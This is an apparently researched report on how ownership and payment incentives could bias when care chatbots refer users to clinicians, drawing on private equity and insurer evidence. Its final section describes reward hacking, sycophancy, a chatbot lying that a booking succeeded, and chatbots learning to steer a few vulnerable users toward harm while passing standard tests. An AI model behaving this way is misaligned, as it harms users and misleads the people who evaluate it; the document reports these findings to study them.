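Many joint owners would fall in between. Talkspace, for example, could lose a subscription to Tee, but it has therapists who can take on Tee's users. Suppose each handover costs the owner an $80 subscription, but each user who then books a visit with the owner's clinicians earns it $60. If no users book, the threshold is 0.20, as for the AI-only company. If all of them book, the owner loses only $20 per handover and the threshold falls to 0.05. If a third book, the threshold is exactly 0.15, though only by coincidence.

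An owner with both fee-for-service and capitated patients could also, in theory, use a different threshold for each group in the same app, handing over everyone in one group and waiting until q exceeds 0.30 in the other. *Too Much or Too Little?* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Konovalov, 2023) shows that sellers of credence goods can discriminate between customers by varying how much advice they give. A human clinician might be reluctant to apply different standards to two patients with the same symptoms, but an owner can make software do so by adding one line to its instructions.

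Higher liability would fix only one of these problems. If a missed need cost the capitated owner $800 instead of $400, its threshold would fall to 0.15. The fee-for-service owner would not change, because it already hands everyone over. Raising that owner's threshold to 0.15 would take a penalty of about $141 for each unneeded visit, and someone would have to establish which visits were unneeded.

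### When patients can go elsewhere

Now suppose the owner has rivals. Patients may leave for another company after a missed need, which raises the owner's average cost per missed need by $250, to $650. The thresholds change as follows.

| Owner | Effect of a handover on the owner | Threshold without rivals | Threshold with rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint owner, fee-for-service | Gains $60 | 0 | 0 |
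| Joint owner, capitated | Loses $120 | 0.30 | about 0.185 |
| AI-only subscription company | Loses $80 | 0.20 | about 0.12 |
| Right threshold for society | | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Competition brings the capitated owner much closer to the right threshold, because patients leave when they notice harm. The same pressure pushes the AI-only company slightly past the threshold, so some people see a clinician when the expected benefit does not justify the cost. Competition does not change the fee-for-service owner's threshold, because its patients cannot tell that some of their visits are unneeded and so have no reason to leave.

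Shapiro argues that competition encourages companies to improve when they can win or protect sales by offering customers more value. Sparing people unneeded visits is valuable, but a company will struggle to win customers by doing it. Insurance makes this even harder, because an insured patient who pays $10 for a session has little reason to ask whether it was necessary.

The $250 figure is also probably too high for mental health care. If only half of the patients whose need was missed recognize it, the expected loss falls to $125. The capitated owner's threshold is then about 0.23 and the AI-only company's is about 0.15.

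Some patients notice the harm and stay anyway. In *Doing Less for More*, Xu, Lim and colleagues (2025) modeled customers who, when a treatment fails, can return to the same expert or go to the trouble of finding a new one. They found that a dishonest expert may first offer a cheap, inadequate treatment as a "hook." When it fails, the customer comes back for the expensive treatment because that is easier than finding another expert.

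A chatbot that remembers every conversation and can book an appointment makes returning very easy. A fee-for-service joint owner might therefore earn more by keeping a user for a few months, collecting the subscription, and selling therapy later. The threshold example leaves this out because its owner decides only once. In the same model, customers can end up worse off when more experts are honest, because customers become more trusting and the remaining dishonest experts exploit that trust.

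### Full clinics, equal payments and complements

The fee-for-service result depends on the owner having room for more patients. If its clinicians have no free appointments, handing over one user means turning away another patient who would also have earned it $60. The owner is still liable for missed needs among its users, so it gains most by giving the appointments to those with the highest q. Its threshold rises from zero to whatever level fills the schedule. Dulleck and Kerschbamer describe the same effect with taxis. A driver gains from a detour only when business is slow, because at busy times the detour means losing another fare.

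Full clinics can also push the threshold too high. If a privately paying patient would earn the owner $140 for the same appointment, handing over an insured user costs the owner $80, and the threshold becomes 0.20. A capitated owner may have to pay for overtime or an outside clinician. If that raises the cost of a visit from $120 to $160, the owner's threshold rises to 0.40.

Empty appointments have the opposite effect. A salaried clinician costs the same with or without a patient, so a capitated owner loses very little by filling a free hour and may readily hand people over to a clinician. A fee-for-service owner keeps nearly all of the $180 when it fills a free hour. UHS has had staff shortages and has missed its target for patient days, so the pressure on its AI could differ between services.

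Paying the same for an AI session as for a visit would not remove the bias, because the AI session is much cheaper to provide. If payers in the example paid $180 for each, the owner would make $120 less by handing someone over, since a visit costs it $120 and an AI session costs it almost nothing. Its threshold would rise from 0 to 0.30, the same as under capitation.

Paying $60 for an AI session would make the profits equal, but the owner would still hand everyone over, because it faces liability only for the people it keeps. Paying $120 would give a threshold of 0.15. To find that figure, a payer would have to know the owner's costs and liability, and it would then be paying $120 for a session that costs almost nothing to provide.

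The thresholds also change if AI and clinicians are complements. If half of the AI-only company's users keep their subscriptions while seeing a therapist, the company loses $40 per handover instead of $80, and its threshold falls from 0.20 to 0.10. A fee-for-service joint owner already hands everyone over, so its threshold stays at zero. A capitated owner's threshold falls if the chatbot helps patients practice between sessions and finish treatment sooner, because each handover then costs less. If the chatbot only leads more people to ask for therapy, the capitated owner has reason to limit access to the chatbot itself.

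How much business an owner has may also determine whether it keeps its clinicians. Banerjee and Wang (2026), in *The Reverse Big Push*, model service firms that can either keep human teams working with AI or replace much of the teams' work with AI. The teams earn a wider margin on each sale, but their salaries are due even when business is slow, so keeping them is more profitable only when the firm has enough business. The model describes offices such as law firms and design studios, but hospitals and therapy companies face a similar choice.

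### The case for joint ownership

A subscription company loses money whenever it tells a user to see someone else. Xu and colleagues cite research on a similar problem in online dating, where a site can profit from making worse matches because its customers then pay for longer. Joint ownership can remove this reason to keep users. In the example without rivals, a user with a q of 0.18 should see a clinician. The fee-for-service joint owner refers that user to one, while the AI-only company keeps them.

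*Referrals* (Garicano and Santos, 2001) gives a more general argument for putting both sides of a referral in one business. It studies professionals who diagnose a case and then decide whether to keep it or pass it to someone better qualified. The referrer knows more about the case than the person receiving it. If referrals have a fixed price, the referrer is tempted to keep the valuable cases and pass on the poor ones, so others become reluctant to pay for referrals. Partners who agree in advance how to share cases and income can make referrals that would not happen between separate businesses.

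However, Garicano and Santos found that sharing in a partnership often distorts the work on cases that nobody refers. A joint owner might therefore end up with a chatbot that is good at spotting who needs a therapist but mediocre at helping everyone else.

Patients may also find the handover easier. With the user's permission, a joint owner can book the appointment in the same app and pass on what the chatbot has learned, so the user does not have to explain everything again. Suppose 60 percent of users attend when the chatbot refers them to an outside clinician, and 90 percent attend when the clinician works for the same company. If these users have a q of 0.5, each attended visit produces an average net benefit of $350. The average net benefit per referral is then $315 with the joint owner and $210 with the outside clinician. The joint owner also finds out what happened at the visit, which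 could help it estimate q more accurately for the next user.

One company is also easier to hold responsible than two. If something goes wrong when different companies own the chatbot and the clinic, the chatbot's developer can say that it recommended care, and the clinic can say that it never heard from the patient. If the AI-only company expects to escape half of its $400 liability this way, its threshold doubles from 0.20 to 0.40, which is worse than the capitated joint owner's.

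Contracts, such as Headspace's with specialist providers, could offer some of these benefits without common ownership. In the example, if a clinic paid the AI-only company $20 for each referral, the company's loss would fall to $60 and its threshold would be exactly 0.15, although US law restricts payments for referrals. Separate companies can also share records. In the model by Xu and colleagues, giving experts access to customers' diagnosis histories reduces deliberate undertreatment, and the experts need not work for the same owner.

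Medicine has long separated doctors from pharmacies, which Dulleck and Kerschbamer explain as a way to stop doctors from profiting from the drugs they prescribe. They argue that separation works better for drugs than for surgery, where diagnosis is hard to split from treatment. A chatbot's referral to a therapist probably falls between the two, because the therapist needs to know the patient's history but could get it from a good written summary.

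Joint ownership looks best when the owner also pays for the consequences of its mistakes. Suppose missed needs sometimes lead to hospital stays, which cost the capitated owner an average of $400 per missed need. Each missed need then costs it $800 in total, and its threshold falls to 0.15 without any change in the law. An insurer that expects to keep a patient for decades has good reason to count such costs. A private equity firm that plans to sell soon has less reason to, unless buyers would foresee the costs and pay less for the company.

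## What happened to human care under private equity and insurer ownership?

Investors and insurers have been buying hospitals, nursing homes and medical practices for decades, so researchers can check some of these predictions against what happened to human care. After private equity firms bought US hospitals and nursing homes, care mostly got worse, and doctors' practices owned by these firms charged more. But researchers also found little change in primary care, and some patients did better after their hospital or clinic was sold.

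### How much care private equity owns

Private equity firms own about 561 US hospitals, according to the Private Equity Stakeholder Project's *Private Equity Hospital Tracker* (2026). That is 11.9 percent of non-government hospitals and 33.6 percent of for-profit hospitals. The Project is an advocacy group critical of the private equity industry, and it defines ownership broadly. For example, it counts Surgery Partners as private equity-owned because Bain Capital holds 38 percent of the publicly traded company. Joint ventures, mostly with nonprofit health systems, make up 23 percent of the 561 hospitals.

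A single deal can substantially change private equity's share of hospitals. PESP had counted only 447 such hospitals in July 2026. Pennic (2026), in *Nearly 1 in 8 U.S. Private Hospitals*, links the increase since then to the $3.9 billion purchase of Select Medical, which mainly runs rehabilitation and long-term hospitals.

Private equity's share is smaller in behavioral health. PESP counts 109 private equity-owned psychiatric hospitals, fewer than the publicly traded company UHS owns by itself. Private equity firms own about one in 14 addiction treatment facilities, according to *Private Equity–Acquired Residential Treatment Facilities vs Other For-Profit Facilities* (Havlik, Busch and colleagues, 2026). That share grew through a surge in acquisitions. *Acquisitions of behavioral health treatment facilities from 2010 to 2021* reports that 32 mental health and addiction facilities were acquired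 in 2010 and 1,330 in 2021. Private equity backed about 60 percent of the acquisitions over that period.

### How the owners earn their return

When a private equity firm borrows to buy a company, the company itself has to repay the loan. Suppose a firm buys a chain of clinics for $100 million, with $40 million from its investors and $60 million of debt. If it later sells the chain for $150 million and repays the loan, the investors have $90 million, more than twice what they put in (ignoring interest). Without debt, they would have gained only 50 percent. Debt also magnifies losses. If the chain sells for $70 million, the investors get back only $10 million of their $40 million.

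Buyers often value such a company at a multiple of its yearly profit. At ten times profit, cutting $1 million from the annual payroll adds $10 million to the sale price, and so does a price increase that brings in another $1 million a year. A roll-up can cut costs by centralizing billing and purchasing, and it can raise prices because insurers find it harder to refuse a large group's prices than a single practice's.

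The owner can also take money out of the company before selling it. It can charge management fees, have the company borrow more to pay a dividend, or sell a hospital's building and have the hospital rent it back. The hospital then owes rent as well as interest. PESP found that real estate investment trusts own the buildings of at least a quarter of private equity's hospitals, compared with about 5 percent of all private hospitals. Steward Health Care, a chain that the private equity firm Cerberus once owned, had sold and leased back its buildings before it went bankrupt in 2024.

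### Complications and deaths in hospitals

Most studies of these purchases compare changes in two groups. If falls rise by five per 10,000 patients at hospitals that private equity bought, and by two at similar hospitals that it didn't, researchers attribute the difference of three to the purchase. This method accounts for lasting differences between the groups. It can mislead if falls were already changing at a different rate at the purchased hospitals, or if those hospitals start to treat different kinds of patients.

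Sneha Kannan, Joseph Bruch and Zirui Song used this method in a 2023 paper in *JAMA*. They compared 662,095 Medicare hospitalizations at 51 acquired hospitals with more than 4 million at 259 others, as The Hospitalist reported. Complications that arose in the hospital rose 25 percent relative to the comparison group. The absolute rise was 4.6 per 10,000 hospitalizations (95 percent confidence interval, 2.0 to 7.2), or about one extra complication per 2,200 hospitalizations.

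After private equity firms acquired hospitals, patient falls rose by 27 percent and bloodstream infections from central lines (tubes into large veins) rose by 38 percent, according to Harvard Medical School's *Quality of Hospital Care After Private Equity Acquisition*. The infections rose even though the hospitals placed 16 percent fewer lines. Deaths in the hospital fell slightly, but the difference had disappeared by 30 days after discharge. The acquired hospitals admitted younger and less disadvantaged patients and transferred more patients elsewhere, which probably explains the temporary drop in deaths. Healthier patients should also have had fewer complications, which makes the rise in complications harder to dismiss.

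In a 2025 paper in *Annals of Internal Medicine*, Kannan, Song and colleagues used Medicare records from 2009 to 2019 to compare emergency departments and intensive care at 49 hospitals acquired by private equity with those at 293 matched hospitals. Miller reports in *Deaths Rose in Emergency Rooms After Hospitals Were Acquired by Private Equity* that emergency departments at the acquired hospitals had seven additional deaths per 10,000 visits, a 13 percent increase from a baseline of 52. The new owners had cut salary spending in those departments by 18 percent and the hospitals' full-time staff by 11.6 percent.

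The researchers think the staffing cuts are the likely explanation for the rise in emergency department deaths, but their data can't separate those cuts from the owners' other changes. Salaries in intensive care also fell by 16 percent, yet deaths there did not change significantly, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Staffing cuts, ED mortality increases follow private equity hospital acquisition, study finds*. That result is hard to interpret because the hospitals were also transferring more of their sickest patients to other hospitals, and any deaths there would not be included in their figures.

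The two papers share several researchers and probably many of the same hospitals, so the second is only partly independent confirmation of the first. A separate team found that patients also reported worse experiences of care after private equity firms acquired hospitals, and that the gap widened each year, according to BIDMC's *Study Shows Patient Care Experience Worsened After Private Equity Acquisition of Hospitals* (2025).

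### Deaths in nursing homes

The most careful work on patient mix is *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare* (Gupta, Howell and colleagues, 2021), which followed 4.2 million short-stay Medicare patients in nursing homes between 2000 and 2017. Private equity firms bought 1,674 of the roughly 12,400 for-profit homes in the data. In a simple comparison, the death rate during the stay or the next 90 days rose by 0.3 percentage points after a buyout, about 2 percent of the average rate.

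That comparison understates the harm because the homes started taking healthier patients after the buyout. To account for this, Gupta and colleagues used how far patients lived from a private equity home. People tend to choose a nearby home (the median distance was 4.8 miles), so someone who lives close to a private equity home is more likely to go there, for reasons unrelated to how sick they are. With this method, the increase in deaths was 11 percent. Strictly, the estimate applies only to people whose choice depends on distance. A further analysis gave a similar average for all the Medicare patients in private equity homes, although some of them did slightly better.

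Hours from nursing assistants, who do most of the daily care, fell by 3 percent. The homes added registered nurses for their sickest patients and appear to have maintained the quality of those patients' care. The extra deaths were mostly among lower-risk patients, whom the homes also kept longer. Medicare pays nursing homes by the day, so a longer stay brings in more money whether or not the patient needs it. Interest payments more than tripled, while reported net income did not change.

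Long-term residents also fared worse. *Association of Private Equity Investment in US Nursing Homes* compared private equity homes with other for-profit homes between 2012 and 2018. Before adjustment for other differences, emergency visits that good routine care might have prevented rose 13 percent more in the private equity homes, and such hospitalizations rose 10 percent more. The larger increase in hospitalizations was only just statistically significant.

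*Care or Profit?* (Orewa, Karabukayeva and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 12 studies of nursing homes and found that private equity ownership was associated with more violations of care standards, more hospitalizations and more deaths, though some care processes improved. However, Gupta and colleagues cite an earlier study of five chains in Ohio that used a similar distance method and found little evidence of decline among long-term residents, though it did not look at deaths.

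### Prices at medical practices and addiction centers

Studies of doctors' practices provide more evidence about prices than about health. Singh, Song and colleagues (2022), in *Association of Private Equity Acquisition of Physician Practices*, compared 578 acquired dermatology, gastroenterology and ophthalmology practices with 2,874 independent ones. The amount paid per claim at the acquired practices rose by about 11 percent relative to the independent ones. These practices also saw more new patients and billed for more long visits. The increase in long visits could mean more attentive care or more aggressive billing, and researchers can't distinguish the two from insurance claims.

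*Private Equity Acquisition in Primary Care and Avoidable Hospitalizations* (Dixit, Philips and colleagues, 2026) cites the team's earlier finding that primary care practices under private equity negotiate prices about 8 percent higher than independent ones. Roll-ups can gain bargaining power through many purchases, each of which may be too small to attract attention. The Federal Trade Commission has sued over one such roll-up, U.S. Anesthesia Partners in Texas.

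Havlik and colleagues studied residential addiction treatment, a setting much closer to mental health care. Between June 2024 and April 2025, their callers posed as people seeking treatment and phoned 127 private equity facilities and 214 other for-profit ones nearby. The private equity facilities quoted an average of $911 a day, against $780 at the others. Within the same area, private equity facilities quoted an average of $128 a day more (95 percent confidence interval about $30 to $226), or $3,840 more for a 30-day stay.

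For that price, the private equity facilities were less likely to offer detox (about 75 percent, compared with 89 percent of the others) or private rooms (12 percent, compared with 26 percent). They pursued potential patients more, making an average of 0.68 follow-up attempts after a call, compared with 0.18 elsewhere. Persistent follow-up might help someone with an addiction get into treatment, or might press them into the wrong program.

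Havlik and colleagues had no data on whether patients recovered, and their single round of calls can't show whether the facilities were already expensive before private equity bought them. They cite a descriptive study that found higher occupancy and lower staffing at psychiatric hospitals owned by private equity.

### Where care held steady or improved

Primary care is the clearest case of little change. Dixit and colleagues compared 24,397 Medicare patients at practices that private equity firms had bought with 121,939 similar patients, for up to 18 months after the purchase. Hospitalizations fell by 1.5 percent, which could easily be due to chance. Preventable hospitalizations barely changed, and the confidence interval, from a 4 percent fall to a 5 percent rise, makes a large effect in either direction unlikely. Emergency visits fell by 1.4 percent, but this result did not hold in every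 version of the analysis.

This is decent evidence against rapid harm, but weaker evidence against harm in the later years of ownership, when a firm is preparing to sell. Some of the comparison patients may have had doctors who worked for hospitals or insurers, so the study can't show how private equity compares with independent practice alone.

The evidence on childbirth is more mixed. *The Impact of Private Equity Hospital Acquisitions on Maternal Health* (Jiao, 2025) compared births covered by Medicaid, the public insurance program for people with low incomes, at 66 acquired hospitals and 290 matched ones. It found no significant change in cesareans among low-risk mothers, length of stay or severe complications. But the acquired hospitals' share of their area's Medicaid births fell by 12 percent. The fall was about 16 percent in states where Medicaid pays especially little compared with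 private insurance, and 7 percent where the gap is smallest, although neither estimate was statistically significant by itself.

Some results are favorable. Jiao notes that earlier researchers found lower mortality among Medicare patients with heart attacks after private equity bought their hospital. *Association Between Hospital Private Equity Acquisition and Outcomes of Acute Medical Conditions* (Cerullo, Yang and colleagues, 2022) examined this question. Jiao also cites a study that found fertility clinics under chain ownership treated more patients and had higher success rates.

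*Hospital acquisitions and 30-day mortality after acute myocardial infarction and stroke* (Bayindir, Busse and Schreyögg, 2026) compared 125 acquired German hospitals with 821 that kept the same owner. After acquisition, deaths within 30 days of a heart attack, adjusted for how sick patients were, fell by 1.24 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 0.44 to 2.04) from a base of 12.8 percent. Stroke deaths did not change significantly. Acquired hospitals became more likely to run a catheterization laboratory, where doctors open blocked arteries, and this could explain the drop in heart attack deaths.

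However, Bayindir and colleagues included every change of owner they could verify, including ordinary mergers, and did not report results by type of buyer. Their study shows that a new owner with money to invest can save lives, but not that private equity firms behave like that owner. An American study of nursing homes gives a reason for caution. *Mergers and Quality Provision in Healthcare* (Chatterji, Ho and Li, 2025) found that violations of health standards fell by 5 percent after chains bought independent homes, and that chains not owned by private equity firms drove the improvement.

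### Why the results differ

What happened depended partly on whether patients could judge the care they were getting. Fertility patients know whether treatment led to a pregnancy, and most pay for it themselves. Nursing home residents may have dementia, and the government pays most of the bill. Gupta and colleagues found that quality fell mainly in homes that depended more heavily on Medicare. Therapy is more like nursing home care than fertility treatment in this respect.

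How hospitals are paid also matters. German hospitals receive fixed prices, so a buyer can't profit by charging more and may instead have to attract patients or offer more advanced treatment. But fixed prices don't guarantee good care. Medicare also pays American hospitals a largely fixed amount per stay, so a hospital that employs fewer nurses keeps the savings.

The effect of private equity ownership on nursing home staffing can depend on local competition. Gandhi, Song and Upadrashta (2026), in *Private Equity, Consumers, and Competition*, found that private equity owners raised spending on staff by $2.08 per patient-day in highly competitive markets. In less competitive ones, they paid for extra registered nurses by cutting cheaper staff. The pattern held among homes that a firm had bought in the same deal, so it isn't simply due to better firms buying in competitive markets.

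Gandhi and colleagues also studied how nursing homes responded when Medicare began publishing star ratings for them in 2008. The ratings gave extra weight to registered nurses but counted licensed practical nurses, who have less training, the same as nursing assistants, who are paid even less. Private equity homes responded more strongly than others, increasing registered nurses by 17 percent and cutting practical nurses by 5 percent relative to comparable homes. They also improved more on inspections and other rated measures. These owners seem unusually good at finding and doing more of what earns money, which helps patients when the ratings reward good care.

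Comparison groups don't solve every problem with these studies. Miller reports that Song and colleagues found private equity tends to buy financially healthier hospitals, so the results may not apply to a struggling hospital that would otherwise close. Most of the studies rely on Medicare patients, who are mainly over 65, and many end before 2020. A purchase also often changes several things at once, such as the owner, the size of the chain and the amount of debt. Gupta and colleagues checked whether changes in chain size explained the increase in deaths by looking only at large chains that stayed the same size, and the increase remained.

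### UnitedHealth and the doctors it owns

Insurers have different reasons to buy doctors' practices. In *UnitedHealthcare Pays Optum Providers More Than Non-Optum Providers*, Arnold and Fulton (2025) used the prices that insurers must publish to calculate the ratio of what UnitedHealthcare pays Optum's doctors to what it pays others. Optum's doctors might be expensive for every insurer, so Arnold and Fulton compared this ratio with the same ratio for competing insurers. UnitedHealthcare's was 17 percent higher, and 61 percent higher where it had at least a quarter of the market.

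A rule on medical spending can make it profitable for an insurer to pay more to clinics owned by the same parent company. Under the Affordable Care Act, insurers must spend a minimum share of premiums, called the medical loss ratio, on medical care and quality improvement, and refund any shortfall to customers. The minimum is 80 percent, or 85 percent for large employers' plans. Suppose an insurer collects $1,000 in premiums from a large employer and spends $800 on care. It owes a refund of $50. If it instead pays its parent company's clinics $50 more for the same visits, its medical spending reaches $850, it owes no refund, and the parent company keeps the $50 as clinic profit.

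Arnold and Fulton are concerned about this kind of gaming, and also that an insurer could put pressure on independent practices by paying them less, which might lead them to close or sell. Their study is descriptive and can't establish either motive. The large gap in UnitedHealthcare's strongest markets could come from high payments to Optum, or from low payments to other practices, because an insurer with many local members can negotiate lower rates.

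The rule can also change the result of the earlier threshold example, in which an owner on capitation loses $120 on each visit. If an insurer is below the required percentage, it can pay its own clinic $180 for the visit and reduce its refund by the same amount. The clinic spends $120, so the group gains $60, the same as the fee-for-service owner. In theory, the same company could want its AI to discourage visits one year and fill its own clinics the next, depending on how much it has already spent on care.

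### UHS and payment by the day

Universal Health Services (UHS), which is not owned by private equity, has also been accused of putting revenue ahead of patients. In July 2020, the US Department of Justice announced that UHS and one of its facilities in Georgia would pay $122 million to settle allegations about their psychiatric care. The government alleged that between 2006 and 2018 UHS hospitals admitted people who did not need inpatient treatment, kept others longer than necessary, and failed to provide adequate staff and supervision. UHS denied the allegations, and the settlement included no finding of liability. The company agreed to five years of outside monitoring.

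In June 2024, the Democratic staff of the Senate Finance Committee published *Warehouses of Neglect*, a report on residential treatment centers for young people. They investigated UHS and three other operators, and described physical and sexual abuse, unsafe buildings and poor treatment. They concluded that the harm followed from the business model, in which operators fill large facilities and keep staffing low to earn more from each day's payment. UHS called the report incomplete and misleading.

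Neither case can show how common these problems were, or whether UHS was worse than similar companies, because investigators go where the complaints are. One of the four operators in the Senate report, Devereux, is a nonprofit, which suggests that daily payments and weak oversight can cause problems even without shareholders. Still, the allegations match what theory predicts for a company paid for each day of care. This history matters more now that UHS owns Talkspace.

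### What carries over to AI

Payment incentives are the influence most likely to carry over from human care to care AI, because the AI's owner considers the same payments when setting its escalation threshold. Nursing homes paid by the day kept low-risk patients longer, and hospitals took fewer Medicaid births after private equity firms bought them. An AI with a user's insurance details could similarly offer earlier appointments to people whose insurers pay more, though this is only an inference from human care.

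Pressure to cut labor probably carries over to care AI too, but it would fall on the clinicians who review the AI's conversations. Suppose a chatbot flags 10,000 conversations a month and each review costs $20, for a total of $2.4 million a year. The owner could halve the flags by raising the escalation threshold, without changing the chatbot users see. That would save $1.2 million a year and, if the company sells for ten times profit, add $12 million to the sale price.

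The star ratings suggest that publishing performance measures for care AI could be a partial remedy. If insurers or regulators published how often a company's AI missed people who needed care, a private equity owner might improve that figure faster than anyone else. But it might also neglect whatever the figure left out, as the nursing homes did with practical nurses.

The harm from thin staffing may not transfer so directly to care AI. Extra patients leave a nurse less time for each one, but a chatbot can serve another thousand users without giving the others less time. Because each additional conversation costs little, an owner saves almost nothing by cutting people off and can afford to offer support at three in the morning to someone who would otherwise have none. However, a single change to an AI's instructions can reach every user the same day, whereas a hospital chain has to cut staff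 one ward at a time.

Human staff can also object. Dixit and colleagues cite several studies that found higher turnover among doctors after private equity bought their practices. These departures disrupt care, but also alert patients and regulators that something has changed. A company that replaces some of those doctors with software loses fewer people when it changes how it treats patients, so outsiders may have to learn about the change from the company's own data.

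## Does earning money from engagement change how a support chatbot behaves?

Nursing homes that were paid by the day kept some patients longer after private equity firms bought them. A chatbot company can similarly profit when people talk longer or come back more often, because heavier use brings in advertising revenue or keeps people subscribed. Companies have published live tests in which training on these measures of use changed what their chatbots said. The tests involved companion apps and general assistants, not therapy chatbots, so any lessons for care AI are inferences.

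### From users' clicks to the chatbot's replies

Chai Research runs an app where people chat with AI characters that act as friends, mentors or fictional figures. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how the company used people's ordinary activity on the app to choose replies.

The app logged what users did after each reply. One version of the method counted a reply as engaging if the user kept writing afterwards, and another counted it if the user did not press the button for a different reply. The researchers then trained a small language model, called a reward model, to predict from the conversation so far whether a new reply would count as engaging. They left the chatbot itself unchanged, but it now drafted four replies to every message, and the app sent only the one with the highest predicted score.

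Adding a reward model made the chatbot's conversations up to 70 percent longer. In a separate 30-day test, the company compared three reward models, each trained to predict something different.

| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in users returning on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user keeps writing | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user does not ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
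| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The replies that were best at keeping people talking were not the best at bringing them back. This matters because care companies earn money in different ways. Talkspace charges a flat monthly fee for Tee, so a longer conversation brings in no extra money and costs more to run. The company therefore has more reason to tune Tee for return visits than for longer conversations. An app that sells advertising gains from both. Irvine and colleagues did not measure whether users were better off.

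Training the reward model on ten times as many examples also added about 11 percentage points to the gain in conversation length, while making the model ten times larger added only about 5. If this holds for newer systems, a company with millions of logged conversations has an advantage in this kind of tuning that a small competitor can't easily buy.

Meta went further and changed the chatbot itself. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) used the heart reactions that people can add to Meta AI's replies. Only about one message in a thousand gets a heart. The researchers chose hearts partly because new users who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to still be using the product in their second week.

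Their reward model learned from a million examples to estimate the chance that a reply would get a heart. They then trained three versions of a chatbot, each with a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness, 0.3 on safety, and either 0, 0.1 or 0.3 on hearts. In a live test with at least a million prompts for each version, the 0.1 weight raised the rate of hearts by 9.7 percent and the 0.3 weight raised it by 28 percent. Helpfulness scores fell by 4 and 16 percent respectively, and safety scores also fell. The reward model also tended to give justified refusals lower scores, since few people send a heart after a refusal.

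The heavily tuned version began saying goodbye for no reason. People often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to receive one. The share of replies with "bye" rose from 0.72 percent to 2.8 percent, and in some conversations the chatbot said goodbye on every turn. Developers call it reward hacking when a model raises its score without doing what the score was supposed to measure.

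Meta trained a chatbot on a signal associated with people coming back, and the chatbot tried to end conversations. Training on a business measure reinforces whatever behavior raises the score. That behavior isn't necessarily clingy, and the company may not foresee it.

Some of the changes would matter a good deal in a support chatbot. Both tuned versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original. In one example, a user says their day is going badly. The original and a tuned version both offer to listen and ask whether the user would like to talk about it. The original then asks what is on the user's mind, while the tuned version ends with encouragement and a list of resources. A distressed person might need that list or might feel brushed off by it. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship, the conversations most like emotional support.

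### When the tests look good

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model ChatGPT used at the time, and the chatbot became noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model validated users' doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

The update combined several changes, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that together these changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

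Before the release, OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers thought its behavior "felt" slightly off. OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, so the company had to choose between the testers' impressions and the users' approval, and it went with the users. It finished the release on April 25. On April 27 it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on April 28 it began to withdraw the update.

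This is OpenAI's own account, and because OpenAI released several changes together, we can't tell from it how much of the problem came from the ratings. It does show that a company can test two versions on real users, pick the one users prefer and end up with the worse one. OpenAI has since promised to block launches over problems like this even when user tests look good. A care company that makes the same mistake may take longer to notice because it has far fewer users to complain.

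Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, measured the effect in a controlled experiment. They trained a small open model on ratings that 1,500 people had given to chatbot replies in 2023. Two years after those ratings, 530 of the same people talked to several chatbots without knowing which was which. Two of the chatbots had this training, one on everyone's ratings and the other adapted to each person's own. People rated these two about four and six points higher on a 100-point scale than the model without this training. The preference was just as strong in conversations about emotional wellbeing, a topic the original study had not assigned.

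An AI grader rated the trained models 0.50 points more sycophantic on a scale from 1 to 10. They also scored 0.63 points higher on relationship-seeking, which means acting like a friend instead of a tool.

These shifts are small, and flattery was not the main thing people liked. The trained models also gave longer and more specific replies. Based on Kirk and colleagues' estimates of how strongly each trait was associated with higher ratings, the gain in specificity corresponds to a rating increase of about 2.2 points, the gain in sycophancy to about 1.1 and the gain in relationship-seeking to about 0.7. These estimates are correlations, but they suggest that a company could train sycophancy out and still keep much of what users value.

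### Harm that only a few users see

A chatbot's behavior can look fine on average while it gives dangerous advice to a small group of people. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* by training chatbots on feedback from users simulated by language models. In the therapy-style conversations, a user described a temptation, such as taking drugs. Some simulated users gave the chatbot good ratings for encouraging them to give in, and the rest preferred sound advice.

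Even when only 2 percent of the simulated users rewarded encouragement, the chatbot learned to recognize them from their background and encourage them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. This strategy gets the best ratings because treating all users the same way would lose the approval of one group or the other.

The problem was also hard to detect. Models trained this way scored about the same as the original model on standard tests of sycophancy and toxic language. A random sample of 100 conversations would include, on average, only two with the users who were getting the bad advice. When the researchers had the models write out their reasoning before replying, the models almost always justified the harmful replies as good for the user.

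The fixes that Williams and colleagues tried only partly worked. Adding ordinary safety examples made little difference in the therapy conversations, even when they made up as much as three quarters of the training data. Filtering harmful conversations out of the training data with another AI often helped, but it backfired in a different task, where the chatbot had to book tickets with a faulty tool. The chatbot trained without the filter learned to lie that the booking had gone through, while the one trained with it learned to talk users out of booking.

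The experiments by Williams and colleagues used only simulated users, some of which the researchers had set up to reward harm. The experiments therefore show what training can do if such users exist, but not how many there are. Simulated users can also be poor stand-ins for individuals. Kirk and colleagues gave an AI each participant's profile and conversations and asked it to rank the chatbots. It picked the participant's favorite 40 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing. Participants' own ratings matched their first choice 69 percent of the time.

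Later research on real conversations suggests that some do. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used AI to examine 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude. They looked for conversations that could lead people to believe false things about the world, let the chatbot make their moral judgments, or hand over personal decisions to it. Distorted beliefs were the most common problem, and severe cases occurred in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. Rates were higher in conversations about relationships and about health and wellness.

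The researchers also found that, among conversations users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for harm got a thumbs-up more often than average. A company that trained on these ratings without correction would reward the conversations it should worry about most. Some users later regretted the results, including some who had sent a partner or relative messages Claude had written and then felt that the words were not their own.

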